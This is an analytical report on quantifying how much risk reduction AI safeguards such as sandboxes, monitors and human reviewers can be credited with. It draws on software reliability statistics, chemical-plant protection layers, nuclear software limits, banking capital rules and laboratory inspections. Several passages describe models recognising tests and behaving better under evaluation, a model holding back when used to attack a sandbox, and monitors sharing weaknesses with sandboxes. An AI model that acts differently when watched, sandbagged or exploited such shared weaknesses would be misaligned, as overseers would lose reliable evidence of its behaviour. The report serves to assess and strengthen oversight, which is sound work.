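Under the rule of three, which Lipsitch and Inglesby applied to the flu laboratories, a tester who runs *n* trials without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. A claim of 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 such trials, and a claim of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000. Drug regulators rely on the same rule. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, if no patient in a trial has a particular side effect, the upper limit on its risk is three divided by the number of patients.

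For very small samples, the exact equation works better than the approximation. Anthropic's first-stage monitor caught all five planted transcripts, but the equation still gives an upper limit of 45% on its miss rate. The test therefore supports a credit of only about 2.2.

Each trial must also test the safeguard, so runs in which no agent tries to escape a sandbox don't count.

Testers may also overlook failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked when a study reports that a drug caused no serious harm. If a search finds only a fraction *d* of the failures, a clean record over *n* trials supports an upper limit of 3/(*d* × *n*) on the failure rate. Anthropic's first search of its test runs found three of the four incidents now known. At that detection rate, 3,000 apparently clean trials would support a limit of 1 in 750 instead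 of 1 in 1,000.

### What one failure does

A failure raises the upper limit but doesn't rule out the claim, because the tester can run more trials.

| Failures seen | 95% upper limit | Trials needed to claim 1 in 1,000 | Trials needed to claim 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 6,300 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 10,500 | 105,000 |

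One failure matters much more in a tiny sample. Anthropic's second monitoring stage discarded one of the five planted transcripts, which raises the exact upper limit on its miss rate to 66%. The test therefore supports a credit of only 1.5, rather than its face value of five.

A safeguard also has to be much more reliable than claimed to have a good chance of passing. One that fails exactly 1 time in 1,000 has only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. For a 95% chance, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 58,000.

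When a program fails during testing and developers fix the fault, keeping the failure in the record and assuming that the repair changed nothing is more cautious than restarting the count from zero. Littlewood and Wright showed this in an earlier result that Salako and Muhammad (2025) discuss in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. Suppose a tester starts with no view about a program's failure rate and wants to be 99% sure that it will handle its next 46 demands correctly. This takes 4,602 trials without a failure. If the program fails on trial 1,000, the tester needs 5,602 trials in total when restarting the count, or 9,229 when keeping the failure in the record.

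### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

The standard for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, thought this reasonable, since even a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But they argued that nobody could show by testing that software met the standard.

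They considered a program that has run for *t₀* hours without failing. To somebody with no other information about it, the chance that it runs for a further *t* hours without failing is

**t₀ / (t₀ + t)**

When *t* equals *t₀*, the chance is one half, so a clean record gives even odds of another clean period of the same length. To get even odds of a billion hours without failure, a tester would first have to watch a billion clean hours, or about 114,000 years.

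NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, a tester running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years on average for the first failure, or 114 years running 10,000 copies at once.

Fixing faults during testing doesn't help enough, because common faults tend to show up first and each remaining one takes longer to find. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed the first few faults. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 faults to meet the aircraft target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

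The same calculations give shorter test times for software that rarely has to act and is quick to test. If a program receives ten inputs a second and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time is 1.1 million years. If it receives one input a month, the time falls to 16 days. Some AI safeguards are closer to the second case. Suppose an agent attempts something harmful ten times a year, and a tester can stage an attempt in a minute. One machine could run 30,000 trials in three weeks, and a hundred machines could run 3 million in the same time.

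Computing time is therefore not the main obstacle to modest claims about AI safeguards. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument after two decades and observed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. The main doubts had shifted to whether the test equipment was sound and could reliably tell a success from a failure. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing could show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

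### What prior belief can add

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have used its parts elsewhere or checked its design mathematically. Bayesian methods express this knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and revise it as test results arrive.

Confidence in a system's reliability can come almost entirely from prior belief, with little added by testing. Littlewood and Strigini considered an assessor who wants to be 50% confident that a system will run for a million hours, after testing it for only a thousand. The assessor had to be 46% confident before the test, which added only four percentage points.

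A developer's track record helps only a little too. If a method has succeeded in all *n* of its past uses, and the assessor had no earlier view of its reliability, the expected chance of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%, which is far from enough to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to use prior knowledge without exaggerating it. Assessors state only the beliefs their evidence supports, then calculate the result under the least favourable prior that fits those beliefs, which *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes as the worst-case prior.

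For example, suppose an assessor wants 95% confidence that a sandbox fails less than 1 time in 1,000. Design evidence justifies a belief of strength *θ* that the true rate is 1 in 10,000 or lower, and nothing more specific. In the worst case, a good sandbox fails exactly 1 time in 10,000, and a bad one fails just over 1 time in 1,000, where the fault is hardest to detect. After *n* clean trials,

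**confidence = θ(0.9999)ⁿ / [θ(0.9999)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(0.999)ⁿ]**

| Belief before testing that the rate is 1 in 10,000 or lower | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,700 |
| 50% | 3,300 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who is 50% confident in the claim before testing needs as many trials as the rule of three requires, while one who is 90% confident needs just over a quarter as many. At 95%, the assessor accepts the claim without any testing, so the reasons for that confidence need as much scrutiny as test results would.

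Good reasons to expect a system to be reliable before testing it mostly come from how people built it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises safety cases for advanced AI because they tend to rely on developers finding no problems at the point of deployment. It points out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout development, not because they didn't crash during tests. A developer that can explain why its sandbox has few possible exits has earned some prior belief that the sandbox is reliable, but one that can cite only clean tests has to run the full number of trials.

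A conservative prior can greatly increase the number of trials needed. For the claim about 46 future demands, one of Salako and Muhammad's conservative priors requires 46,861 clean trials instead of 4,602, and a total of 52,320 if there is one failure. With some priors, no number of later successes can make up for a single failure. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes how further successes can even lower an assessor's cautious estimate when the evidence is weak and the trials may be related, because those successes also fit a system that is not quite good enough.

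The method has received the most attention in work on self-driving cars. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) argue in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that knowledge from before the road tests could greatly reduce the driving needed. But *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) found that with 43 deaths in the record, a conservative prior required 10 to 20 times as many miles as other methods.

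In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) warn that logs which count errors without separating missed dangers from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. Their example is a safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two misses, for an overall error rate of 1 in 12,500. But if only 50 of those decisions involved real danger, the monitor missed 1 danger in 25, so its credit is 25.

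### Failures that safeguards share

Testing each safeguard separately takes far fewer trials than testing them together. In the example with the sandbox, monitor and reviewer, where each fails 1 time in 100, about 300 trials of each without a failure would support those rates. Multiplying the rates gives a combined failure rate of 1 in a million, which would take about 3 million trials of the whole chain to confirm directly. An assessor who accepts the combined rate from the 900 separate trials alone is assuming that the safeguards fail independently.

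The beta-factor model, a standard engineering method, shows what happens if they don't. It splits each safeguard's failures into two groups. A fraction *β* comes from causes that disable every safeguard at once, and the rest are independent. For *n* safeguards that each fail with probability *p*, the chance that all of them fail on the same attempt is approximately

**βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ**

With *p* = 0.01 and *β* = 10%, the shared part is 0.001 and the independent part is less than one in a million. At ten attempts a year, including the shared part raises harm from 0.00001 to about 0.01 a year.

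| Share of failures common to all three | Harmful events per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00001 | 100,000 years |
| 0.1% | 0.00011 | 9,000 years |
| 1% | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| 10% | 0.01 | 100 years |

If the shared fraction *β* is 10%, the three safeguards together earn a credit of 1,000 instead of a million. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely help, while reducing *β* to 1% would make harm ten times rarer. The model is crude because a real fault might disable two safeguards and leave the third working, and *β* is often a matter of judgement. But even when *β* is small, shared failures add more to the risk than independent ones.

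Experiments with software support the concern. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) describes a test in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. According to Littlewood and Strigini, this is partly because some inputs are harder for every version, just as some cases mislead several human checkers.

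Shared failures can also stay hidden through very long tests. Butler and Finelli describe program versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, any two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a tester could watch for a hundred years and most likely never see it. Testers of AI safeguards can save some effort by taking the attacks that got past one safeguard and trying them on the next. They still need enough successful attacks, and a safeguard that fails 1 time in 100 provides only about 30 in 3,000 attempts.

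### When the safety argument is wrong

All these calculations assume that the reasoning behind them is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk estimate gives the chance of disaster only if the argument for it is correct. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

**P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)**

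Suppose a developer calculates a 1 in a million risk of disaster. An assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the developer's argument is wrong, and a 10% risk of disaster if it is. The case where the argument is right adds about 0.000001 to the total risk, and the case where it is wrong adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. The total is therefore about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the developer's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

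The formula also limits how much credit safeguards can earn. If the inherent risk was 10%, their credit was 100,000 by the developer's calculation. Allowing for a 1% chance of error cuts that to about 100. Even if better test results reduced the first part of the formula to zero, the total would hardly change.

Ord and colleagues divide possible mistakes into mistakes in the theory, in the model that applies it, and in the calculation. They cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors. Many of those errors were small, and retractions cover only the most obvious flaws, so neither figure directly estimates how often safety arguments are wrong. Anthropic's record suggests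 that 1% may be an optimistic error rate for such arguments, since one of its four risk ratings in February 2026 relied on filters that were off for a large group of contractors.

When the calculated risk is already tiny, the true risk could be much higher but only slightly lower. Ord and colleagues argue that a second, independent argument can reduce this uncertainty, though it can't remove it, since no argument is ever certain. If each argument had a 1% chance of being wrong, both would be wrong 1 time in 10,000, and the risk in the example would fall to roughly 1 in 90,000. The two arguments would have to be independent, unlike Anthropic's claims about good behaviour and monitoring, which both depend on the model being bad at hiding what it does.

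In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to measure confidence in part of an argument that an AI system could not help with cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. An assessor needed to be 99.3% confident in each component to be 95% confident in all seven, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each, confidence in all seven would be only about 70%. Barrett and colleagues doubted that developers could reach such high confidence, especially about future events, and a complete safety case has many more components. They noted that alternative arguments for the same claim could raise overall confidence.

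### Why AI tests can count for less

The rule of three requires trials that are independent and representative of real use, and trials of AI systems are often neither. A developer might run 30 scenarios a hundred times each and report 3,000 clean trials. If the outcome depends mostly on the scenario, the evidence is closer to 30 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 10% instead of 0.1%. Littlewood and Strigini also warned that the same software can seem much more reliable to one user than to another, because they use it differently. A model's record on short coding tasks may therefore be weak evidence of its reliability on long tasks with access to company servers.

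#### Models that recognise tests

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 746 records of AI activity, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model a few yes-or-no questions about each record. A model's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

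These scores measure what models can do when asked. They don't show how often a model thinks about the question during a test, or whether it then behaves differently. The scores also depend on which records were used, since the models tended to judge conversations with Claude as more realistic than those with other systems.

Other evidence suggests that models' ability to recognize tests already interferes with testing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one advanced model's alignment because the model mentioned so often that it was being tested that the results would be unreliable. In all six models studied, researchers could also tell test prompts from real ones by examining the model's internal activity, so a model may distinguish between them even if it never mentions a test.

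If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, only the tests it fails to recognise provide evidence about real use. If it recognises 80% of them, 3,000 clean trials provide only as much evidence as 600, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. If it recognises all of them, the trials set no limit. A model may also behave worse when it believes that nothing is real, in which case the trials would overstate its failure rate.

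A model's ability to recognise tests is a bigger problem for claims about its behaviour than for claims about the barriers around it. Human experts will try just as hard to break a sandbox during a test, and testers can run a monitor on attacks that people wrote in advance. Those trials can support credit for the safeguard even if the model recognises every test. But if testers rely on the model to attack the sandbox, the model may hold back and make the sandbox look stronger than it is.

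#### Updates that make old trials stale

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that trials support a reliability claim only for the version of the software tested. Changing one line of code could introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no limit to how much harm a bad repair might do. In AI, the model, the monitor and the sandbox can all change within a few months. To support a claim of 1 in 10,000 for each version, a developer that replaced its model every two months would need about 500 clean trials a day.

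If the sandbox has not changed, old trials with scripted attacks are still good evidence of how well it stops those attacks, though a new model may think of others. Results from an earlier model can also justify some prior belief about its successor, but an assessor should enter them as a belief of limited strength, like the *θ* in the sandbox example, and not add the old trials to the new total.

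## What limits do other industries place on credit?

People often have to decide how far to trust a safeguard long before it has passed thousands of trials. Chemical engineers, nuclear inspectors and bank supervisors therefore cap the credit that a safeguard of a given type can earn, however good its owner believes it to be, unless the owner produces stronger evidence.

### Layer of protection analysis, step by step

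In December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, and the resulting vapour cloud exploded. A group of regulators and companies then suggested that depots use layer of protection analysis to decide how reliable their overfill protection had to be.

An analyst takes one cause and one consequence at a time, such as a tank's level gauge sticking during filling and a worker dying in an explosion. Suppose the gauge sticks once every two years and, with no safeguards, the tank overflows each time. The vapour might not ignite, or nobody might be nearby, so suppose 1 overflow in 10 would kill someone. That gives 0.05 deaths a year.

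The analyst then credits the safeguards. If a separate high-level alarm prompts an operator to stop the pump in nine cases out of ten, the figure falls to 0.005. If the company's target is 0.00001, the figure is still 500 times too high, and the company has to add another safeguard or change the process. A full study repeats this for every cause of an overflow and adds up the results before comparing the total with the target.

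So far this is ordinary multiplication. The method's discipline comes from its rules about which safeguards may enter the calculation. AIChE's *Spotlight on Safety* gives three tests:

- **Effective.** The safeguard prevents the harm when it works as designed. An alarm that sounds after the petrol has spilled does not prevent the spill.
- **Independent.** It shares nothing with the initiating fault or with the components of another credited layer. If the high-level alarm took its reading from the stuck gauge, it would stay silent and earn nothing, and the gap would grow from 500 to 5,000.
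- **Auditable.** Somebody can check that it works as claimed. An experienced operator who "would surely notice" fails this test.

A safeguard can qualify for credit against one hazard but not another. Primatech, a process safety consultancy, warns that analysts often make mistakes when deciding whether a safeguard qualifies.

### The ceiling of ten

IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries, allows a credit of at most 10 for the ordinary control system that runs a plant from day to day. Kenexis, an engineering consultancy, says in a podcast that an analyst may also use the control system only twice in one scenario, and that it counts as one of those uses if the system's failure started the trouble. Ed Marszal of Kenexis adds that a standby controller, which takes over if the main one fails, does not amount to redundancy.

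Analysts also usually credit an operator's response to an alarm with cutting risk by a factor of about 10, provided the operator has a clear signal, a known procedure and enough time to act.

A company that wants more credit has to install a dedicated safety system, normally with its own sensors, logic and valves. It also has to build and maintain that system to a safety integrity level (SIL), each of which covers a tenfold range of risk reduction.

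| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A higher level also requires the company to develop and operate the system more rigorously, so more credit takes more work to earn. The tank needs a SIL 2 system to provide the remaining 500-fold risk reduction, or SIL 3 if the alarm depends on the gauge.

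### What happened when companies did the sums

After Buncefield, depot operators sent their analyses to Britain's Health and Safety Executive. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven of them in detail. Most used some unsuitable or very uncertain data. In every analysis, several estimates depended mainly on human performance. Some analysts split a cause into several smaller errors and multiplied their probabilities as if they were independent. One company set a target of one in a million without stating what the risk was or who faced it.

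*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the guidance that followed, lists other common failings, including optimistic figures for human error, double counting of the benefit from human tasks, and no allowance for common-cause failures. It also shows how easily hidden dependence enters a calculation. An analyst might take credit for workers seldom being near a tank, but an overflow will itself bring them there if the site sends operators to investigate. Emergency vehicles could also ignite the vapour.

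Investigators did not fully understand why the Buncefield vapour had exploded instead of burning as a flash fire. Until they did, the guidance tentatively proposed giving no credit for the chance that a similar cloud in still air would ignite without exploding. Analysts were to treat an explosion as certain if the cloud ignited, although the true probability might be much lower.

These reviews give a practical reason to cap credit. Under a cap, an analyst who wrongly believes that an operator misses only 1 alarm in 1,000 still gets a credit of only about 10, which limits the damage from the error. The method was also useful despite poor numbers. Most of the studies came from consultants who told their clients to install high-integrity overfill protection, and Chambers and colleagues thought this was good advice given the problems they had found.

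### Nuclear limits on a single system

Spare pumps at a nuclear site protect against random breakdowns, but a design error or a fire can disable all of them at once. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which licenses nuclear sites in Britain, therefore advises in its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) that claims for systems with backups should generally be no better than one such common-cause failure in 100,000 demands.

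ONR describes the figure as its judgement of the best that current data and methods could support for a simple system. For complex or novel equipment, it suggests 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000 may be more suitable. It says an operator who needs greater reliability should provide at least two independent safety measures. ONR does not rule out a better figure in exceptional cases where an operator has strong evidence.

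#### Software

The limits for software are tighter. According to ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors, operators should normally claim a probability of failure no lower than about 0.3, which is a credit of roughly 3. They can claim more credit with a robust justification, but the lowest probability of failure they can claim for any single computer-based safety system is 1 in 10,000, even though SIL 4 nominally extends to 1 in 100,000.

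The difference comes from how software fails. Simple hardware mostly breaks at random, so a second copy will probably still work when the first has failed. Software fails when particular inputs reach a hidden fault, so a second copy that receives the same inputs is likely to fail too. The usual methods of calculating reliability also don't work for complex programs.

To earn more than the basic credit, an operator must show that developers followed good standards throughout, and must get people independent of the suppliers to search the finished system for faults. If they find many, the inspector should doubt the development process too. Statistical testing can support the case. For a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 at 99% confidence, ONR expects about 46,000 tests without a failure, on the same configuration the plant will use.

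#### Adding up small credits

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation warns inspectors about operators who combine several modest systems to claim a large total reduction in risk. Ordinary computer-based systems that happen to offer some protection should together earn credit for reducing risk by a factor of no more than about 10 in any one accident sequence. An operator who wants more credit should have to justify each of them as a full safety system.

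Multiplying the credits of two computer systems may not be justified, even if both systems are high quality. Despite much research, ONR considers it an open question whether anyone can demonstrate that two complex systems will not tend to fail on the same demands. At Sizewell B, a reactor in Suffolk, the protection had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands. The designers reached this figure by multiplying a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 demands for the primary system by 1 in 10,000 for the secondary one, arguing that this was justified because the secondary system was simple hardware. ONR still expects a simple hardware backup when a plant needs more reliability than one computer system can provide, though it will consider two different computer systems case by case.

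This precedent is awkward for AI developers because sandboxes and automated monitors are both complex software. The nearest equivalent to Sizewell B's simple backup would be something like a machine with no physical network connection.

The guide also tells inspectors to reject any claim that a system detects 100% of its own faults, and to assume that a hidden fault remains until the next test that would find it. Under that rule, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters would have kept their credit on the contractor platforms only if someone had regularly tested them there.

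#### The 2026 revision

ONR is now rewriting its principles. It consulted on a draft between July and September 2026 and expects to publish the final version in December, according to its *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). In the draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), the principles on common-cause failure and programmable systems no longer give a numerical limit. They still give the reasoning, that common-cause failure limits reliability however many backups there are, and that claims of high reliability need diverse and separate equipment.

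ONR (2026) says the revision is meant to simplify the text and avoid prescribing detailed methods. It does not argue that the old figures were wrong, and the 2023 guide for inspectors still contains the software limits. But if ONR adopts the draft unchanged, inspectors will rely more on judgement, and operators will find it harder to predict how much credit a system can earn.

### Banks and the 20% limit

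Banks must hold capital, money from shareholders and other investors that can absorb losses. Part of it covers operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events such as fraud. Under Basel II, a set of international rules agreed in 2004, a bank could calculate this part with its own statistical model if its supervisor approved. The model had to estimate the annual loss that the bank would exceed in only one year in a thousand.

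A bank that had insured itself against fraud could reasonably argue that this safeguard reduced the capital it needed. The Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* allowed a reduction for insurance, but capped it at 20% of the total operational-risk charge. A bank with a modelled charge of £1 billion could therefore reduce it to no less than £800 million, a credit factor of 1.25.

The insurance also had to come from a third party with a good credit rating. Banks had to count less of a policy as it neared its end, and none of it once 90 days or fewer remained. They also had to discount for the possibility that the insurer would not pay. The Basel Committee similarly limited credit for independence between losses. A bank had to add together its estimates for different kinds of loss, as if the worst of each would happen at once, unless it could satisfy its supervisor that its assumptions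 about how the losses were related were sound.

Despite these limits, the Basel Committee (2016) proposed in March 2016 to abolish the models, calling them "unduly complex" and finding that they had left some banks with too little capital. Results also varied too much between banks. The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) attributed this partly to the wide range of modelling practices and concluded that the variation had eroded confidence in published capital ratios.

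The Basel Committee made its final decision the following year, replacing banks' own models with a single formula based on a bank's income and its losses over ten years. *Finalising Basel III* (2017) points out that banks had an incentive to produce low estimates when their own models set their requirements, and that some of the largest losses, such as fines for misconduct, are hard to predict with such models.

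For other risks, the committee kept internal models but limited their total benefit. A bank's own calculation of its risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of the standard calculation, which limits the credit for its models to a factor of about 1.4.

The percentages don't apply to a sandbox because they concern the size of financial losses, and insurance pays out after the harm instead of preventing it. The history is more relevant because supervisors approved each model individually and still could not compare the results across banks. AI risk ratings have the same weakness, since one developer's "very low" may not mean the same as another's. Developers also have a similar incentive if a low rating lets them release a model.

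### The three safeguards with ceilings

In the earlier example, a sandbox, a monitor and a human reviewer guard against an AI agent that attempts 10 harmful actions a year. If each of the three fails 1 time in 100, together they let through 0.00001 harmful events a year.

Suppose an analyst applies the chemical industry's rules and finds that the sandbox and the monitor run on the same servers, under the same administrator account. One fault or one stolen password could disable both, so they count as a single layer. The reviewer is the second. With a ceiling of 10 on each, the result is

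**10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 harmful events a year**

That is one every ten years, 10,000 times the claimed frequency. Removing one layer's credit of 100 raises the frequency by a factor of 100, and cutting the two remaining credits from 100 to 10 each raises it by another factor of 100.

| What the developer can demonstrate | Credit | Harmful events per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original claim, accepted in full | 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 100,000 years |
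| Sandbox and monitor share infrastructure | 10 × 10 | 0.1 | 10 years |
| All three are independent | 10 × 10 × 10 | 0.01 | 100 years |
| All three are independent, and the sandbox has earned 100 | 100 × 10 × 10 | 0.001 | 1,000 years |

Showing that the safeguards are independent therefore makes the calculated risk ten times lower without improving any of them. The developer could run the monitor on separate machines with separate administrators, and feed it from a record that neither the agent nor the sandbox can alter. Engineers could then switch off the safeguards one at a time and confirm that the others still work. This test might have exposed the shared setting on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

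The third row gives the same result as the earlier calculation in which one failure in ten was shared by all three safeguards. In this example, a ceiling of 10 has about the same effect as an explicit allowance for shared failures, and the analyst doesn't have to guess how many failures are shared.

Raising the sandbox's credit to 100 would take evidence about how its developers built it and, by the rule of three, at least 300 trials without a failure. The risk would still be ten times the target of one event in 10,000 years that the developer set in the earlier example. To meet that target, the developer would have to add a better safeguard or give the agent fewer opportunities.

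The safeguards must also pass the other tests. An overnight monitor is not effective against quick damage, and a monitor whose settings the agent can change is not independent of the initiating fault. If the reviewer keeps no record of decisions, nobody can audit the review. Excluding the reviewer and counting the other two safeguards as one layer gives one harmful event a year in the example.

ONR's rule on small credits would also give 0.1 events a year, because it would limit the combined credit for the sandbox and the monitor to a factor of about 10. This limit would apply even if they ran on separate servers, unless the developer justified each as a full safety system.

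### Are ceilings a good idea?

A ceiling is crude, because a monitor that misses 1 harmful action in 1,000 gets the same credit of 10 as one that misses 1 in 10. A ceiling can also be too generous, because people may treat the maximum as an entitlement. If a reviewer did no better than Anthropic's testers, who earned a credit of 1.16, the harm in the second row would rise from 0.1 to about 0.86 events a year. Operators in a chemical plant get 10 on the assumption that they have a clear alarm and time to respond. Under ONR's draft, which is even more cautious about time, a power reactor should manage for about 30 minutes after a fault without any human action. A person approving hundreds of an agent's commands has neither a clear alarm nor time to respond.

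Bank modellers raised a similar complaint when regulators proposed replacing banks' own models with a formula. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016), in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*, criticised the formula as unstable and insensitive to risk. AFME, a lobby group for banks in Europe, later objected that Britain's version gives no credit for insurance, which it considered inconsistent with other banking rules. AFME's objection has some force, since a valid policy reduces a bank's losses.

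Ceilings might also discourage investment. If a developer improves its monitor so that it misses 1 action in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10, harm falls a hundredfold but the rating stays the same. The safety integrity levels largely solve this problem by letting a company earn more credit through better evidence. A ceiling that didn't allow this would be much harder to defend.

ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* shows that, under the banking reforms, Canada includes a bank's past losses in the calculation while Australia does not, so an Australian bank gets no reduction for a clean record. But removing the credit need not end the work it rewarded. Risk managers quoted in *Op risk managers say models will survive phase-out of AMA* expected banks to keep investing in internal models after the models stopped determining the published requirement. They had an interest in saying so, but banks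 do have other uses for the models, just as a developer has reasons beyond its rating to want a good monitor.

A worse incentive is to pile up mediocre safeguards. If four safeguards each earn a credit of 10, their credits multiply to 10,000 on paper, and the four may cost less than one good safeguard backed by evidence. That is a reason for AI assessors to copy ONR's limit on combined small credits as well as the chemical industry's limit on credit for each safeguard.

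The most serious objection to applying these figures to AI is that they came from hazards that don't adapt. A ceiling of 10 reflects experience with stuck gauges and distracted operators, not with an agent that searches for weaknesses. ONR partly allows for this by listing the "nature of threat" among its reasons for a stricter limit, and it assesses cyberattacks separately. For AI, 10 is therefore better read as a limit for accidental failures only.

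Other industries' tests for whether a safeguard counts apply to AI more easily than their numerical limits do, because a monitor that shares a password with the sandbox is a poor second layer whatever the hazard. AI rules have so far adopted only part of this approach. The EU's Code of Practice requires a safety margin but doesn't cap the credit that a type of safeguard can earn. Developers would also need a target to compare the resulting risk rating with, and Stelling and colleagues found that most company frameworks lack one.

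## What do audits find, and what do they miss?

In the chemical industry, a safeguard earns credit only if somebody can audit it. But an auditor can check whether a safeguard exists, whether people follow its procedures, or whether it works, and these checks can give very different results.

| Question | A treatment that kills anthrax | A monitor for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | The laboratory has the equipment and a written method | The monitor is running everywhere the agents work |
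| Do people follow the procedure? | Staff record how they treated each batch | Staff read every alert and log their response |
| Does it work? | Nothing grows from the treated material | The monitor catches staged attacks, and somebody stops them in time |

Only checking whether a safeguard works can measure its probability of failure on demand. The other checks can show that a safeguard deserves no credit, for example because somebody has switched it off. But if the safeguard passes them, an assessor still doesn't know whether its credit should be 2 or 200.

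### What laboratory inspectors checked

Before an American laboratory can work with select agents, it needs FBI background checks, an initial government inspection, and written plans for security, safety and accidents. According to Anderson-Samways and Acharya, inspectors return every three years before renewing the registration. They also visit when a laboratory wants to add a microbe, after a serious breach, and for spot checks. Their checklists are based on the national biosafety guide and work well for known hazards with known controls.

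Dugway, a US Army site, shipped live anthrax for twelve years. A laboratory registered for that long would have been due for about four renewal inspections, plus any spot checks. Dugway's staff had a method for killing the bacteria and believed it worked. An inspector could have confirmed that staff used the method without discovering that some of the bacteria survived.

Even testing the treated material can miss survivors. Suppose ten live spores remain in a batch and a technician tries to grow bacteria from 5% of it. The sample has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of containing no live spores, so the batch would probably pass.

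According to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016), the programme's reporting forms also did not require laboratories to identify failed inactivation, so the total number of such incidents between 2003 and 2015 is unknown. At a hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives (2016), a speaker said that regulators and researchers had long overlooked this kind of failure. The request for GAO's study had come, by coincidence, two weeks before the discovery at Dugway.

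The inspectors were not fully independent either. The US health department (HHS) helps run the programme and has laboratories of its own. GAO found that the programme had referred failed inactivations at various laboratories for possible enforcement, but had not referred two incidents at HHS in 2014. The programme had no consistent written criteria for these decisions. That could explain the difference without any favouritism, but it also means outsiders can't tell whether the programme favoured HHS.

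Inspection results also have to reach someone who can act on them. In another review, GAO found that federal departments and agencies relied mainly on inspections to oversee their high-containment laboratories, but some did not routinely report the results to senior officials. OpenAI had a similar problem with warning signs that an internal team noticed in May 2026.

The inspections had some value. Three former CDC officials told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that licensing was very effective and that some laboratories never passed initial registration. The officials had worked on the programme, so they may have been inclined to think well of it. In 2015, HHS recommended that the programme consider having outsiders test select-agent material. Such tests might have caught the failures that checks of equipment and paperwork missed.

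### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

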